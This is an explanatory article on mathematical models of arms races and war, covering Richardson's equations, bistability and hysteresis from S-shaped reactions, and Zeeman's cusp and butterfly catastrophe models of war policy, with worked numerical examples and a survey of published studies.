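# Sudden jumps and hysteresis in models of war and arms racing

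## What do equilibrium, jump and hysteresis mean in a model of an arms race?

In mathematical models of conflict, a sudden jump is a large change in the level of arms or fighting that follows a small change in underlying conditions. Hysteresis is the persistence of the new level after those conditions return to what they were. Some models of war and arms racing produce both. In these models, two rivals can stay lightly armed for years while hostility slowly rises, then arm quickly and remain heavily armed even after hostility has dropped below the level at which the buildup began. Other models, including the oldest and best known, cannot produce this pattern. The difference matters to anyone hoping to end an arms race, because it determines whether removing the cause would be enough. The same question now arises about companies and states competing to build artificial intelligence.

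Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist, meteorologist and Quaker, developed the oldest model. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, but the work became widely known only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' role in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

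### Richardson's two equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of two countries, measured for instance by military spending. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The first country arms faster the more arms the second one has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. It arms more slowly the more arms it already has, because they are tiring and expensive to keep up, and the coefficient a measures this effect. The last term, g, is a standing grievance, which is positive when the country is dissatisfied with its rival and negative when it is mostly content. For the second country, l, b and h play the same roles as k, a and g. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

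The levels of arms are the model's state variables, the quantities it explains. The model takes the reactions, expenses and grievances as given. Modellers call one of these a control parameter when it changes slowly compared with the levels of arms. Most of what follows is about how a state variable responds to such a change.

An equilibrium is a pair of levels at which neither country's arms are changing. Setting both rates to zero gives two straight lines, and they cross at

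$$x_0 = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl}, \qquad y_0 = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl}$$

An equilibrium is stable if the arms return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if a small disturbance grows. The derivation in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* tracks the distance from equilibrium, which turns out to be a sum of two terms of the form $e^{\lambda t}$, with

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-(a+b) \pm \sqrt{(a+b)^2 - 4(ab-kl)}\right]$$

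Both values of λ are negative, so that every disturbance dies away, exactly when

$$ab > kl$$

For the equilibrium to be stable, the product of the expense coefficients must exceed the product of the reaction coefficients. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) interpret this in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* as "economic self-restraint" outweighing "mutual fear". Grievance affects where the equilibrium lies but not whether it is stable.

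Suppose the two countries are alike, each with an expense coefficient of 2 per year, a reaction coefficient of 1 and a grievance of 3 (made-up figures, in arbitrary units of arms). The condition holds because the product of the expense coefficients, 4, exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients, 1. Each country therefore settles at 3 units of arms, whatever the starting point.

Smith points out that the stability of an arms race is different from strategic stability. Two countries could settle at a steady level of arms and still fight, and runaway growth in arms could in principle end in bankruptcy instead of war.

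The condition also depends on how countries react. Richardson tried a version in which each side responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. That version is stable for all positive coefficients, and Richardson judged it inadequate because arms races do happen. Delay can make a stable equilibrium unstable. Faria and Martynyuk let both the reaction and the expense term respond to past levels of arms, and found that an equilibrium with ab > kl loses its stability once the delay passes a definite limit. With the made-up figures above, that limit is about half a year. Beyond it, the two countries' arms levels swing around the equilibrium in widening cycles, and no second resting level appears.

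### Why the linear model has no second resting level

Two different straight lines cross once, or never if they are parallel. If the lines coincide, every point on them is an equilibrium, but none is isolated. Richardson's model therefore has at most one isolated equilibrium, so it cannot have bistability, which means two stable equilibria under the same conditions.

The single equilibrium also moves smoothly. In the example, raising both grievances from 3 to 3.3 increases each country's arms from 3 units to 3.3, and lowering the grievances again brings the arms back down along the same path.

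The model comes closest to a jump when the reaction coefficients change. With expense fixed at 2 and grievance at 3, a reaction coefficient of 1.5 puts the equilibrium at 6 units, and 1.9 puts it at 30. At 2 there is no equilibrium, and above 2 both countries arm without limit. To an observer, this could easily look like a sudden switch from peace to racing. But the model has no hysteresis, because if the coefficient falls back to 1, the equilibrium at 3 returns and arms come down to it, however high they have climbed.

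In the unstable case, the outcome does depend on the past. With an expense coefficient of 2, a reaction coefficient of 3 and a grievance of −3, the equilibrium is again at 3 units each, but it is unstable. The negative grievance means that each side is well disposed to the other. If the combined arms start above 6 units, both countries arm without limit despite their goodwill. If they start below 6, both disarm. Richardson took the first possibility seriously. He thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intent is really defensiveness, so the accuser sees a large grievance (g or h) where there is really a large reaction coefficient (k or l).

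The model does not settle at either a restrained or an armed level, although its behaviour looks much like two such alternative states. An arms race grows without limit, and disarmament continues past zero into negative numbers, which Richardson interpreted as trade and cooperation outweighing threat. Adding a rule that arms never fall below zero makes total disarmament a resting point. That rule already makes the linear model nonlinear, but the race still grows without limit. A stable armed level requires a further nonlinearity, in how strongly each side reacts as arms accumulate.

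Richardson thought that Europe before 1914 was an unstable case of this kind. He used the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, and assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients. The model implies that the yearly growth of the combined budget, plotted against its size, should fall on a straight line. Four points did, with a slope of about 0.73 per year. The line reached zero growth at £194 million, the spending that goodwill between the alliances "would just have covered", according to Richardson, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point*. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million.

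The fit is strikingly close, with the excess over £194 million roughly doubling every year, from about £5 million in 1909 to 11, 21, 45 and 95 million in the next four years. But the line has two free parameters and is fitted to only four points. Smith notes that pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, could produce the same exponential growth without any reaction to the rival. Richardson also knew of other wars that no arms race had preceded. Later attempts to estimate the equations from military spending have mostly found little sign of a steady relation. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 were a partial exception, but that relation seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. The equations are more useful for working out what follows from mutual reaction than for explaining what caused any particular war.

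### Two stable levels and the fold between them

Bistability requires a nonlinear relationship somewhere in the model. You can get a feel for it by pushing the ends of a plastic ruler towards each other until it bends into an arch, then holding the right end level while tilting the left. The state variable is the height of the ruler's middle, and the control parameter is the tilt of its left end.

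With the left end close to level, the ruler has two stable equilibria, one arched upwards and one arched downwards. An unstable equilibrium lies between them. The forces balance there too, but the slightest touch upsets them, so nobody sees the ruler in that shape. If the ruler starts arched downwards and someone slowly tilts the left end up, it shifts only a little at first, then snaps into the upward arch at a certain tilt.

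The ruler snaps because the downward arch has ceased to exist. As the tilt grows, the downward arch and the unstable shape become more and more alike, and at the critical tilt they merge and vanish. This is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation* defines as two equilibria colliding and disappearing as a parameter changes. The simplest equation that has one is

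$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 - m$$

While m is positive, there is a stable equilibrium at $-\sqrt{m}$ and an unstable one at $+\sqrt{m}$. As m falls, they move closer together and meet when m reaches zero. When m is negative, the right-hand side is positive everywhere, so x must increase past the point where they met. Richardson's equations have no such fold because they never have two separate equilibria that could meet.

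The ruler shows hysteresis because the upward arch stays when the left end returns to level, and the downward arch comes back only when that end is tilted well past level in the other direction. Gomez, Moulton and Vella (2016), in *Critical slowing down in purely elastic 'snap-through' instabilities*, measured where the fold lies in strips of this kind. They tilted one end of a 24-centimetre plastic strip at about 21 degrees and slowly drew the ends apart. The strip lost its second shape when the ends were 10.4 millimetres short of full stretch. Their analysis shows that the snap depends only on the ratio of the tilt to the square root of this shortening. With the ends fixed at that distance, a strip arched downwards should therefore snap up at about 21 degrees of upward tilt. By symmetry, ignoring gravity, it should snap back only at about 21 degrees of downward tilt. Over the 42 degrees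 in between, the strip's shape depends on its history as well as its tilt.

Hysteresis remains however slowly the control parameter changes, because the two folds are at different values of that parameter. This distinguishes it from a delay, with which it is easily confused. Liu, Gomez and Vella (2020), in *Delayed bifurcation in elastic snap-through instabilities*, calculated that when the parameter changes at a steady rate, the snap comes somewhat after the fold. This lag depends on the rate and shrinks as the change gets slower.

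In an arms race with this structure, hostility would correspond to the tilt and the level of arms to the arch. Two pairs of rivals with the same hostility, costs and fears could then have very different levels of arms only because one pair had been through a crisis and the other had not.

### Slow pressure and sudden shock

You can also flip the ruler by pushing its middle across with a finger, without changing the tilt. A gust of wind turns an umbrella inside out in the same way. The push carries the state past the unstable equilibrium, which separates the starting points that lead to one stable state from those that lead to the other. The control parameter stays the same, and no equilibrium vanishes. If the push is too weak to carry the state past the unstable equilibrium, the state returns to where it was.

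For rival countries, a slow rise in hostility would resemble the tilt, and a border clash that sets off a sudden mobilisation would resemble the finger. In practice the two probably work together. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe how gradual change can leave a system's state almost untouched while moving the boundary closer, so that a disturbance the system would once have absorbed is now enough to flip it. The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to the size of the event just before it. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) note that a tiny step past a threshold can change an ecosystem dramatically, as can a large outside impact, which is the more obvious explanation.

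The distinction also affects how a system can return to its earlier state. Shallow lakes turn from clear to murky when nutrients pass a critical level, and they clear again only when nutrients fall to a substantially lower one. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing most of the fish can sometimes return a lake to a lasting clear state without lowering nutrients that far, provided they are not too high. A bistable system can therefore return either through a large enough change in conditions or through a temporary shock, but the shock works only if the old state still exists under present conditions.

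A jump can also depend on how fast conditions change. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish jumps caused by a bifurcation and jumps caused by random disturbance from a third kind, which needs neither a fold nor a shock and occurs when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving equilibrium.

Much of the literature on such jumps is called catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that René Thom founded. A note from the University of Hong Kong's philosophy department explains that Thom used "catastrophe" to mean a sudden change, close to the Greek sense of a turn-around, and not a disaster. Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), likewise explains the name by the abrupt changes in behaviour that gradually changing forces can cause. Both a sudden disarmament and a sudden war would be catastrophes in this sense.

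## When does an arms race model have two stable levels of arms?

An arms race model can have two stable levels if each country's reaction to its rival's arms rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Richardson's reaction term is a straight line, so a country responds the same way to ten more enemy ships whether the enemy had none before or a hundred. Suppose instead that a government barely responds to a handful of ships, responds strongly once the rival's fleet is large enough to alarm it, and stops increasing its response when it runs out of money, shipyards and recruits. A graph of this reaction against the rival's arms is S-shaped.

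Both bends in the S are necessary, at least while hostility is zero or more. Hostility and reaction push arms up, and cost pulls them down in proportion to their level. If the reaction only flattened, the upward push would start at or above the downward pull and then drop below it once, which gives a single stable level. If the reaction only steepened, there could be a stable low level with an unstable one above it, but past the unstable one arms would grow without limit. With both bends, push and pull can balance at three levels, of which the lowest and highest are stable. (Where there is goodwill instead of hostility, the rule that arms cannot fall below zero can stand in for the lower bend.)

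### A worked example

Take two identical rivals with arms x and y:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + \frac{y^2}{1+y^2}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = a - by + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

The letters differ from Richardson's. Here a is hostility, which he wrote as g and h, and b is the cost of arms. All the figures below are illustrative, in arbitrary units. The reaction to a rival with 0.1 units of arms is about 0.01. It rises to 0.5 when the rival has 1 unit, and approaches but never reaches 1 as the rival adds more. It rises most steeply when the rival has $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, units.

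Any gap between these rivals closes, because the better-armed country bears the higher cost and faces the weaker opponent. The two therefore end up level, and one equation is enough to find where:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

Ecologists use the same equation for lakes that suddenly turn murky. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Gromov and Upmann, 2021) surveys the version in which x is the phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from farmland, b is the rate at which phosphorus settles or washes out, and the S-shaped term is phosphorus coming back out of the sediment. Its mathematical results also apply to the two rivals, but its grounds for the S shape do not, because they are observations of sediment.

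With a cost of 0.52 and hostility of 0.05, the equation has equilibria at about 0.13, 0.58 and 1.31 units. An equilibrium is stable if the slope of the reaction there is less than the cost, because a small increase in both countries' arms then adds less to the reaction than to the cost, and arms fall back. The slopes are about 0.24, 0.65 and 0.35, so the first and third equilibria are stable and the middle one is not. This is Richardson's condition ab > kl again, applied near each equilibrium instead of to the whole model.

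The middle equilibrium is the threshold between returning to the low level of arms and rising to the high one. If a crisis raises both countries from 0.13 to 0.5 units, they gradually fall back, but if it raises them to 0.7, they keep arming until they reach 1.31, even though hostility has not changed.

### Once around the loop

At a fold, push and pull are equal, and so are their slopes:

$$a = bx - \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}, \qquad b = \frac{2x}{(1+x^2)^2}$$

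Putting the second equation into the first gives the hostility at which the fold happens:

$$a = \frac{x^2(1-x^2)}{(1+x^2)^2}$$

For a cost of 0.52, the slope condition holds at two levels of arms, about 0.31 and 0.96. The corresponding values of hostility are 0.0735 and 0.0196.

If both countries start with no arms and hostility rises slowly from zero, arms reach 0.13 units when hostility is 0.05 and 0.24 when it is 0.07. When hostility reaches 0.0735, arms are at 0.31 and the low equilibrium disappears. The next small increase in hostility makes both countries' arms jump to about 1.44 units, more than four times as much.

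Suppose this alarms the two governments and they bring hostility back to 0.07. Arms barely change. At 0.05, each country holds 1.31 units, compared with 0.13 before the jump. At 0.02, each still holds 1 unit. The high equilibrium disappears only when hostility drops below 0.0196, and arms then fall to about 0.04. The rivals therefore have to remove nearly three quarters of the hostility present at the jump to undo it.

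### When cost changes too

The width of this loop depends on the cost of arms. Solving the fold equations for other costs gives the following values.

| Cost of arms, b | Low level disappears when hostility rises above | High level disappears when hostility falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.062 | −0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.56 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
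| 0.65 | no jump | no jump |

As arms get more expensive, the two folds move closer together. They meet when the cost equals the steepest slope of the reaction, $3\sqrt{3}/8$ (just under 0.65), and hostility is exactly 1/8. On a plot of hostility against cost, the two lines of folds meet there at a sharp point called a cusp. The cusp catastrophe, the standard form for jumps with two control parameters, is named after this point.

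Above that cost, arms levels always change smoothly, though they can still change fast. With a cost of 0.70, increasing hostility from about 0.13 to 0.20 raises each country's arms from 0.3 units to 1, and lowering hostility again brings them back along the same path.

At the other end of the table, where the cost is below 0.5, hysteresis becomes irreversibility. The high level survives even with no hostility, because each country's reaction to the other is enough to offset the upkeep. With a cost of 0.48 and zero hostility, total disarmament is stable, but so is an armed level of 1.33 units. Two countries that had armed during an earlier quarrel would stay armed after their hostility had disappeared. Gromov and Upmann find the same boundary at 1/2 for lakes, where a lake below it stays murky even if the inflow of phosphorus stops.

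However, "irreversible" is a little too strong for arms, because hostility, unlike the inflow to a lake, can be negative, which means goodwill. In the example, goodwill of just over 0.020 would bring both sides down from the armed level. An agreement that cut both arsenals below the unstable equilibrium of 0.75 units would also work, because the arsenals would then keep falling on their own.

A change in cost can also end an arms race or start one. Suppose hostility stays at 0.05 and two rivals are armed to 1.31 units at a cost of 0.52. If the cost rises past about 0.55, the high level disappears and arms fall to around 0.11 units. The cost can then return to 0.52 without restarting the race. If the cost instead falls below about 0.44, two restrained rivals will begin to race even though neither has become more hostile. A technology that made weapons cheaper could cause this.

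In the original units, the cost b is the expense coefficient multiplied by the level of arms that provokes half the maximum reaction, then divided by that maximum. So b falls if weapons become cheaper, if a lower level of arms causes alarm, or if the capacity to respond grows. The critical values of b depend on the formula chosen for the S-shaped curve. If fourth powers replace the squares, which makes the threshold sharper, two stable levels become possible when b is below about 1.07 instead of 0.65, and irreversibility begins at about 0.57 instead of 0.5. The sequence from smooth change to hysteresis to irreversibility stays the same.

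### What published models find

Nonlinear versions of Richardson's equations are common, but relatively few have two stable levels of arms. Whether one does depends on where the nonlinearity enters the equations and how strong it is.

*Dynamics of two-actor cooperation-competition conflict models* (Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues, 2008) contains the published model closest to the worked example. Its two actors can be people, groups or nations, and its variables are their emotional states, which range from negative to positive. Each actor drifts back towards neutral at a rate of 0.9 and reacts to the other through a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and flat at both ends. When both respond in kind, they settle at neutral if the reaction strength is below 0.9. Above 0.9, neutral becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one with both actors positive and one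 with both negative.

Liebovitch and colleagues mostly set each actor's standing disposition, the counterpart of Richardson's grievance, to zero. Varying it in their equations produces the hysteresis loop. With a reaction strength of 3, which they use, the folds are at dispositions of about −1.42 and +1.42. Two actors in the mutually negative state would both need a disposition above +1.42 before that state disappeared.

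They also simulated a temporary change of strategy in a version where each actor's gain is the other's loss. In this version, one actor ends up in the positive state and the other in the negative. When the losing actor alone changed its way of reacting for 0.75 time units and then switched back, the change had no lasting effect. The two actors swapped states permanently when the change lasted 1.5 units.

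A model with an S-shaped reaction can still have only one stable level. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) treats a conflict as a long series of small encounters, in each of which a country may escalate or de-escalate. The probability of escalating is an S-shaped function of the rival's aggressiveness. The case plotted in the paper has a single stable point. For identical rivals, the equations have two stable levels only if the size of each escalation step, multiplied by the steepness parameter of the curve, is more than twice the rate at which aggressiveness returns to its base level. When the curve is gentle, the model behaves much like Richardson's linear model in the stable case.

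Two stable levels can also come from how weapons are made. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) considered weapons whose production becomes more efficient as it expands. They expected this of arsenals that rely heavily on software and electronics. They found that several stable equilibria can exist, with both countries better off at a lower one. In the worked example, the cost line would bend and the reaction line could stay straight. An arms control agreement could then have a lasting effect by moving both countries to the lower equilibrium, which neither would have a reason to leave.

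Other nonlinear models have no second stable level. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, assumed that countries care about their arms relative to those of others, so that doubling everyone's arsenal changes nobody's reaction. Under his conditions, every path approaches a single line of equilibria, along which the ratios between arsenals are fixed. History can still matter, since countries that start at different points on the line stay there. But the line has no gaps to jump across, and no threshold separates restraint from racing.

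Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, let hostility vary with the level of arms up to a fixed limit. Such a limit could in principle produce the upper bend of an S-shaped curve. They analyze when a single equilibrium stays stable and how far the level of arms can move from it, but they do not look for a second equilibrium.

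Arms can also escalate abruptly without a second stable level. *The Nonlinear Dynamics of International Conflict* (Wolfson, Puri and Martelli, 1992) presents a model that combines economic and political constraints. Depending on the parameters, its paths converge, explode, oscillate or become chaotic, but the paper does not list two coexisting stable levels among these regimes. Faria and Martynyuk (May 2026) describe a "hard" loss of stability in a delayed Richardson model. When the delay is just past the stability limit, arms levels go into growing swings instead of a small steady cycle, without any fold.

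### Are real reactions S-shaped?

The worked example assumes an S-shaped reaction, but there is little evidence on whether governments react that way. In *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, Pruitt and Nowak (2014) developed a theory of escalation around S-shaped reactions and drew seven testable hypotheses from it. They acknowledged that suitable laboratory tasks did not yet exist and that only one study had used real-life measures.

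The upper bend is the easiest part to believe, since no country can spend more than it has. But the ceiling has to be low enough for rivals to reach it before they go to war. The pre-war budgets that Richardson plotted showed no sign of levelling off. If Europe had a stable armed level in those years, it was above any level in the data. Faria and Martynyuk put a ceiling on hostility in their own model and say that it reflects "the hope that the human resource of hatred is finite".

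The lower bend has some experimental support. In the laboratory study *Peace Agreement, Intractable Conflict, Escalation Trajectory*, participants repeatedly chose how to respond to a rival's violence. They were slow to anger and tended to answer hostile acts with somewhat milder ones, which fits a weak initial reaction. But they escalated gradually when the rival remained intransigent, so the steep middle section did not appear. The participants were also individuals responding to a scenario, whereas a defence ministry has budgets, committees and procurement schedules that could make its reactions either smoother or more abrupt.

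Some governments have announced how they would react to other countries' arms. Smith cites Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Taken literally, this policy makes Britain's reaction a straight line, because Britain must add one ship for each ship either navy adds, with no minimum before it responds and no upper limit.

Military spending data could in principle reveal the shape of the reaction curve, but the usual statistical methods are poorly suited to finding it. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found a long-run link between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's equations describe. An S-shaped reaction could produce results like this, because most attempts to estimate the equations have looked for a constant reaction. In the worked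 example, rivals at rest sit on the two gentler parts of the curve, where the slopes are 0.24 and 0.35. They pass through the steep part only during a jump, so annual data would contain few observations of it. But countries that do not react to each other at all would also produce weak and unstable estimates. Trying curved reactions until one fits would not settle the matter, since Smith warns that researchers can keep searching over measures and functional forms until they confirm what they already believed.

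Military spending in Greece and Turkey does seem to have two levels. *The prisoner's dilemma and regime-switching in the Greek-Turkish arms race* (Spagnolo, 2000) modelled each country as choosing either a high or a low share of military spending, and estimated how likely it was to switch. Both levels were very persistent, as the worked example predicts, but the estimates did not fit the idea that each country was reacting to the other. They were more consistent with bureaucratic and political inertia inside each country.

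How countries can bring spending down depends on why it stays high. If mutual reaction keeps two countries at the high level, a joint cut that takes both below the threshold will last, because each side's lower arms then keep the other's low. If each country stays at the high level for internal reasons, its rival's disarmament does little to lower its spending, and the pressure to return to high spending comes from its own ministries and arms industry.

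## How does the cusp model turn threat and cost into sudden war?

The best-known war model in catastrophe theory derives jumps from public opinion within a single country, rather than from two countries' reactions to each other's arms, as in the two-rival model. Threat and cost pull public opinion in opposite directions. As the threat slowly rises, a government that has been making concessions suddenly declares war, and as the cost slowly rises, a government at war suddenly surrenders. Zeeman and C. A. Isnard published the model in 1976, and it was prominent enough for Sussmann and Zahler (1978) to make it their main example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*.

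### What Thom's theorem covers

The cusp model can be pictured as a marble in a landscape of hills and valleys, with so much friction that the marble only rolls downhill and stops at the bottom of its valley. The marble's position is the state variable, and the height of the ground is the potential. As the landscape slowly changes shape, the marble follows its valley until the valley flattens out and disappears, and then it rolls into another one. Thom's theorem classifies the ways valleys can appear and disappear when a few control parameters shape the landscape.

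Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, states the theorem for two control parameters. The potential must depend smoothly on the two controls and on any number of state variables. It must also be generic, which roughly means that its qualitative form survives very small alterations. Near any equilibrium, a smooth change of coordinates then turns the potential into one of three standard forms: an ordinary equilibrium, which moves smoothly as the controls change, a fold, or a cusp. Genericity is a mild condition, because an arbitrarily small change can make any potential generic.

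Hassler Whitney had already described the fold and the cusp in 1955. Thom's list for up to four controls has seven types, including the butterfly, discussed below. Rosser (2003) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* that there are eleven types with five controls and infinitely many with more.

The theorem requires the system to move downhill on some function, but modellers don't need to know what the function is. Jones (1975), in *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems*, points out that if a system is known to settle at equilibria, a suitable function must exist. The theorem does not cover systems that settle into cycles or chaos, so it does not apply to the swings in delayed versions of Richardson's equations. Jones also notes that when the controls change almost as fast as the state, the state strays from its equilibrium, though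 its path stays organised around the equilibria.

The theorem is most useful for reducing the number of state variables. A country's policy towards a rival includes troop movements, sanctions, speeches and secret talks, and putting them all on one scale from surrender to attack seems crude. In *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications*, Ian Stewart (1983) answers a similar complaint about Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs by arguing that even if a thousand variables describe the dog's behaviour, the jump takes place along a single combination of those variables when there are only two effective controls. Stewart adds that this helps less in practice than it sounds, because an experimenter would still have to find the combination and hold every other influence constant.

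Zeeman went further, writing that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". This is too strong, because the rate-dependent jumps that Ashwin and colleagues describe need no fold, and Stewart says the theorem does not cover every kind of discontinuous relationship. Stewart thinks it shows that some kinds are more fundamental than others and are therefore sensible to try first.

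### One crossing, with numbers

The standard potential for the cusp has one state variable, x, and two controls, a and b:

$$V(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{bx^2}{2} - ax$$

(These letters are not the hostility and cost of the two-rival model.) The equilibria lie where the slope of V is zero:

$$x^3 - bx - a = 0$$

If you plot every solution above the plane of a and b, you get a smooth surface with a pleat in it. The top and bottom sheets of the pleat are valleys of the potential, and so stable. The middle sheet is the ridge between them. At the edges of the pleat a valley and the ridge merge, which happens where the slope of the equilibrium equation is zero as well, so that $3x^2 = b$. Substituting this into the equilibrium equation gives $a = -2x^3$, and eliminating x gives the boundary:

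$$27a^2 = 4b^3$$

This curve has a sharp point at a = b = 0. There are two stable equilibria inside the curve, where $27a^2$ is less than $4b^3$, and only one outside it.

If b stays at 3, the boundary is at a = −2 and a = 2. A system that starts on the bottom sheet with a = 0 is at x = −1.73. Raising a to 1 moves x only to −1.53, and raising it to 1.9 moves x to −1.18. At a = 2, x reaches −1, where the bottom sheet ends, and jumps to 2. If a then falls, x is still 1.73 when a returns to 0, and the system stays on the top sheet until a reaches −2, where x drops from 1 to −2.

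Zeeman calls a the normal factor because x simply rises with a when b is zero or negative. He calls b the splitting factor because raising it pushes the two sheets apart. When a is zero, the stable states lie at $\pm\sqrt{b}$, so they are 2 units apart when b is 1 and 4 units apart when b is 4.

In the two-rival model, hostility is roughly the normal factor and the cheapness of arms is the splitting factor. Because the theorem is local, the standard form is a good guide to the pattern of jumps but a poor guide to where they happen once conditions are far from the cusp. Close to the cusp, at a cost of 0.60, it puts the two folds at hostilities of 0.102 and 0.090, within 0.001 of the exact values. At a cost of 0.48, it puts the lower fold at −0.011, but the exact value is −0.020.

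### Hawks, doves and a government that wants support

In the war model, the controls are threat and cost, and the state variable is the country's policy, which ranges from surrender through appeasement and neutrality to blockade and full-scale attack. Zeeman calls threat and cost conflicting factors because threat pushes policy towards attack and cost pushes it towards surrender. In the standard form, the difference between them is the normal factor and their sum is the splitting factor.

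When threat and cost are both low, most people favour a nearly neutral policy. When both are high, opinion splits into hawks, who want to attack, and doves, who want to give in, with few people in between. A graph of support against policy then has two humps with a dip in the middle. The graph is the potential turned upside down, so a government that keeps adjusting its policy to gain support climbs a hump the way the marble rolls into a valley.

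The model has no units, but made-up ones help to show how it works. Let T be threat and C be cost, and set

$$a = T - C, \qquad b = \frac{T + C - 6}{4}$$

Opinion then begins to split when threat and cost are both 3. Negative values of x are conciliatory, zero is negotiation, and positive values are aggressive.

Suppose threat and cost rise together, and the government leans slightly towards conciliation. Its policy is about −1 when both are at 5, and it concedes more as they rise, reaching about −1.58 when both are at 8. If the threat then rises to 9 while the cost stays at 8, policy hardens a little, to −1.43. When the threat reaches 10, policy reaches −1, the conciliatory hump disappears, and policy jumps to 2. A 25% rise in threat, from 8 to 10, has taken the country from appeasement to attack.

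Surrender is a sudden jump in the opposite direction. A country fighting at a threat of 8 keeps fighting while the cost rises from 8 to 10, and then its policy drops from 1 to −2. This fits Zeeman's description of a nation that escalates a war as its costs rise, until they reach a limit and it surrenders.

The war also continues after the threat falls below the level that started it. With cost still at 8, the attack began at a threat of 10, but the attacking hump doesn't disappear until the threat drops to about 6.75.

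Compromise is an equilibrium throughout, but an unstable one. With threat and cost both at 8, negotiation gets less support than slightly more hawkish or more dovish policies, so a government that tried it would move towards one side and keep moving. Zeeman calls this middle zone inaccessible.

A small difference between threat and cost can also decide whether a country moves toward war or away from it. In two hypothetical countries, threat and cost rise together from low levels to about 8. Threat stays 0.1 above cost in the first country and 0.1 below it in the second. Both begin close to neutrality, but the first ends at 1.61 and the second at −1.61. Zeeman calls this divergence and suggests it could explain why two equally strong nations with similar public opinion respond to a conflict in opposite ways.

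Zeeman attributes five properties to every cusp: two modes of behaviour, sudden jumps between them, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle and divergence. He advises anyone who finds one of these to look for the other four, and to treat the process as a candidate for a cusp if more than one turns up. A later textbook, *Complex systems research in Psychology*, lists the same five among its "catastrophe flags" for testing such models. Looking for several properties is reasonable because each one alone can have other causes. For example, a war can start suddenly because of a sudden attack, and public opinion can be divided without any government jumping between the two camps.

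The model also has a way out of war that avoids a jump. If threat and cost both fall from 8 to 3, the two humps merge and an attacking policy moves smoothly from 1.58 to 0. Zeeman describes the same detour for water, which can turn from liquid to gas without boiling if temperature and pressure take it around the critical point. For a country at war, lowering both threat and cost can lead to negotiation, while raising the cost alone leads to a sudden surrender.

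### Making room for compromise

Negotiated settlements do happen at high stakes, so a model that rules them out is missing something. Zeeman's remedy is the butterfly catastrophe, which has two more controls, c and d:

$$V(x) = \frac{x^6}{6} - \frac{dx^4}{4} - \frac{cx^3}{3} - \frac{bx^2}{2} - ax$$

Setting a and c to 0, b to −4 and d to 5 gives five equilibria: stable ones at −2, 0 and 2, and unstable ones at −1 and 1. Surrender, negotiation and attack can therefore all persist under the same conditions, and a disturbance has to push policy more than 1 unit from negotiation to keep it from returning there.

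Raising d, which Zeeman calls the butterfly factor, widens the range of conditions under which negotiation is stable alongside surrender and attack. With a and c at 0, that range runs from b = −d²/4 to b = 0. The bias factor, c, shifts the whole pattern to one side and destroys the compromise if it is strong enough. In the war example, Zeeman holds c and d constant and varies only threat and cost. This leaves open what d corresponds to in the real world, which a mediator would need to know.

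Zeeman also applied catastrophe theory to the arms race itself. Jones lists that model separately from the one about war policy but does not describe it. The war-policy model does not represent an arms race, because it has only one government and treats the threat as an outside factor, with no second country reacting to what that government does.

### When does the government jump?

All the thresholds above depend on an assumption about how the system moves between equilibria when there is more than one. Thom's theorem describes only where the equilibria are, so, as Rosser notes, anyone using a fold or a cusp has to make this assumption separately.

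The war model uses the delay rule, under which a system stays in its present state until that state disappears. Under the alternative, the Maxwell rule, a system switches as soon as another state becomes better. In the example, the two humps are equally high when threat and cost are equal, so with cost at 8, a government following the Maxwell rule would go to war as the threat rose past 8 and stop as it fell below 8. Policy would still jump, from −1.58 to 1.58, but there would be no hysteresis.

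Natural systems can follow either rule. Zeeman again uses the example of water, which ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature, following the Maxwell rule. But with enough care, liquid water can be heated well past its boiling point and vapour can be cooled below its normal condensation point, in which case the water follows the delay rule.

Which rule fits a government depends on whether it compares all policies or only those close to its current one. Zeeman's government adapts its policy continuously to increase its support, so it considers only small changes. At a threat of 9, attack would have about 3.3 more units of support than conciliation, but the government stays with conciliation because moving gradually toward attack would first lose it about 0.5 units. (This dip in support is about 1.6 units deep at a threat of 8 and gone at 10.) A government that chose the most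 popular of all policies would already have switched to attack. A border clash could also push policy across the dip before it disappears.

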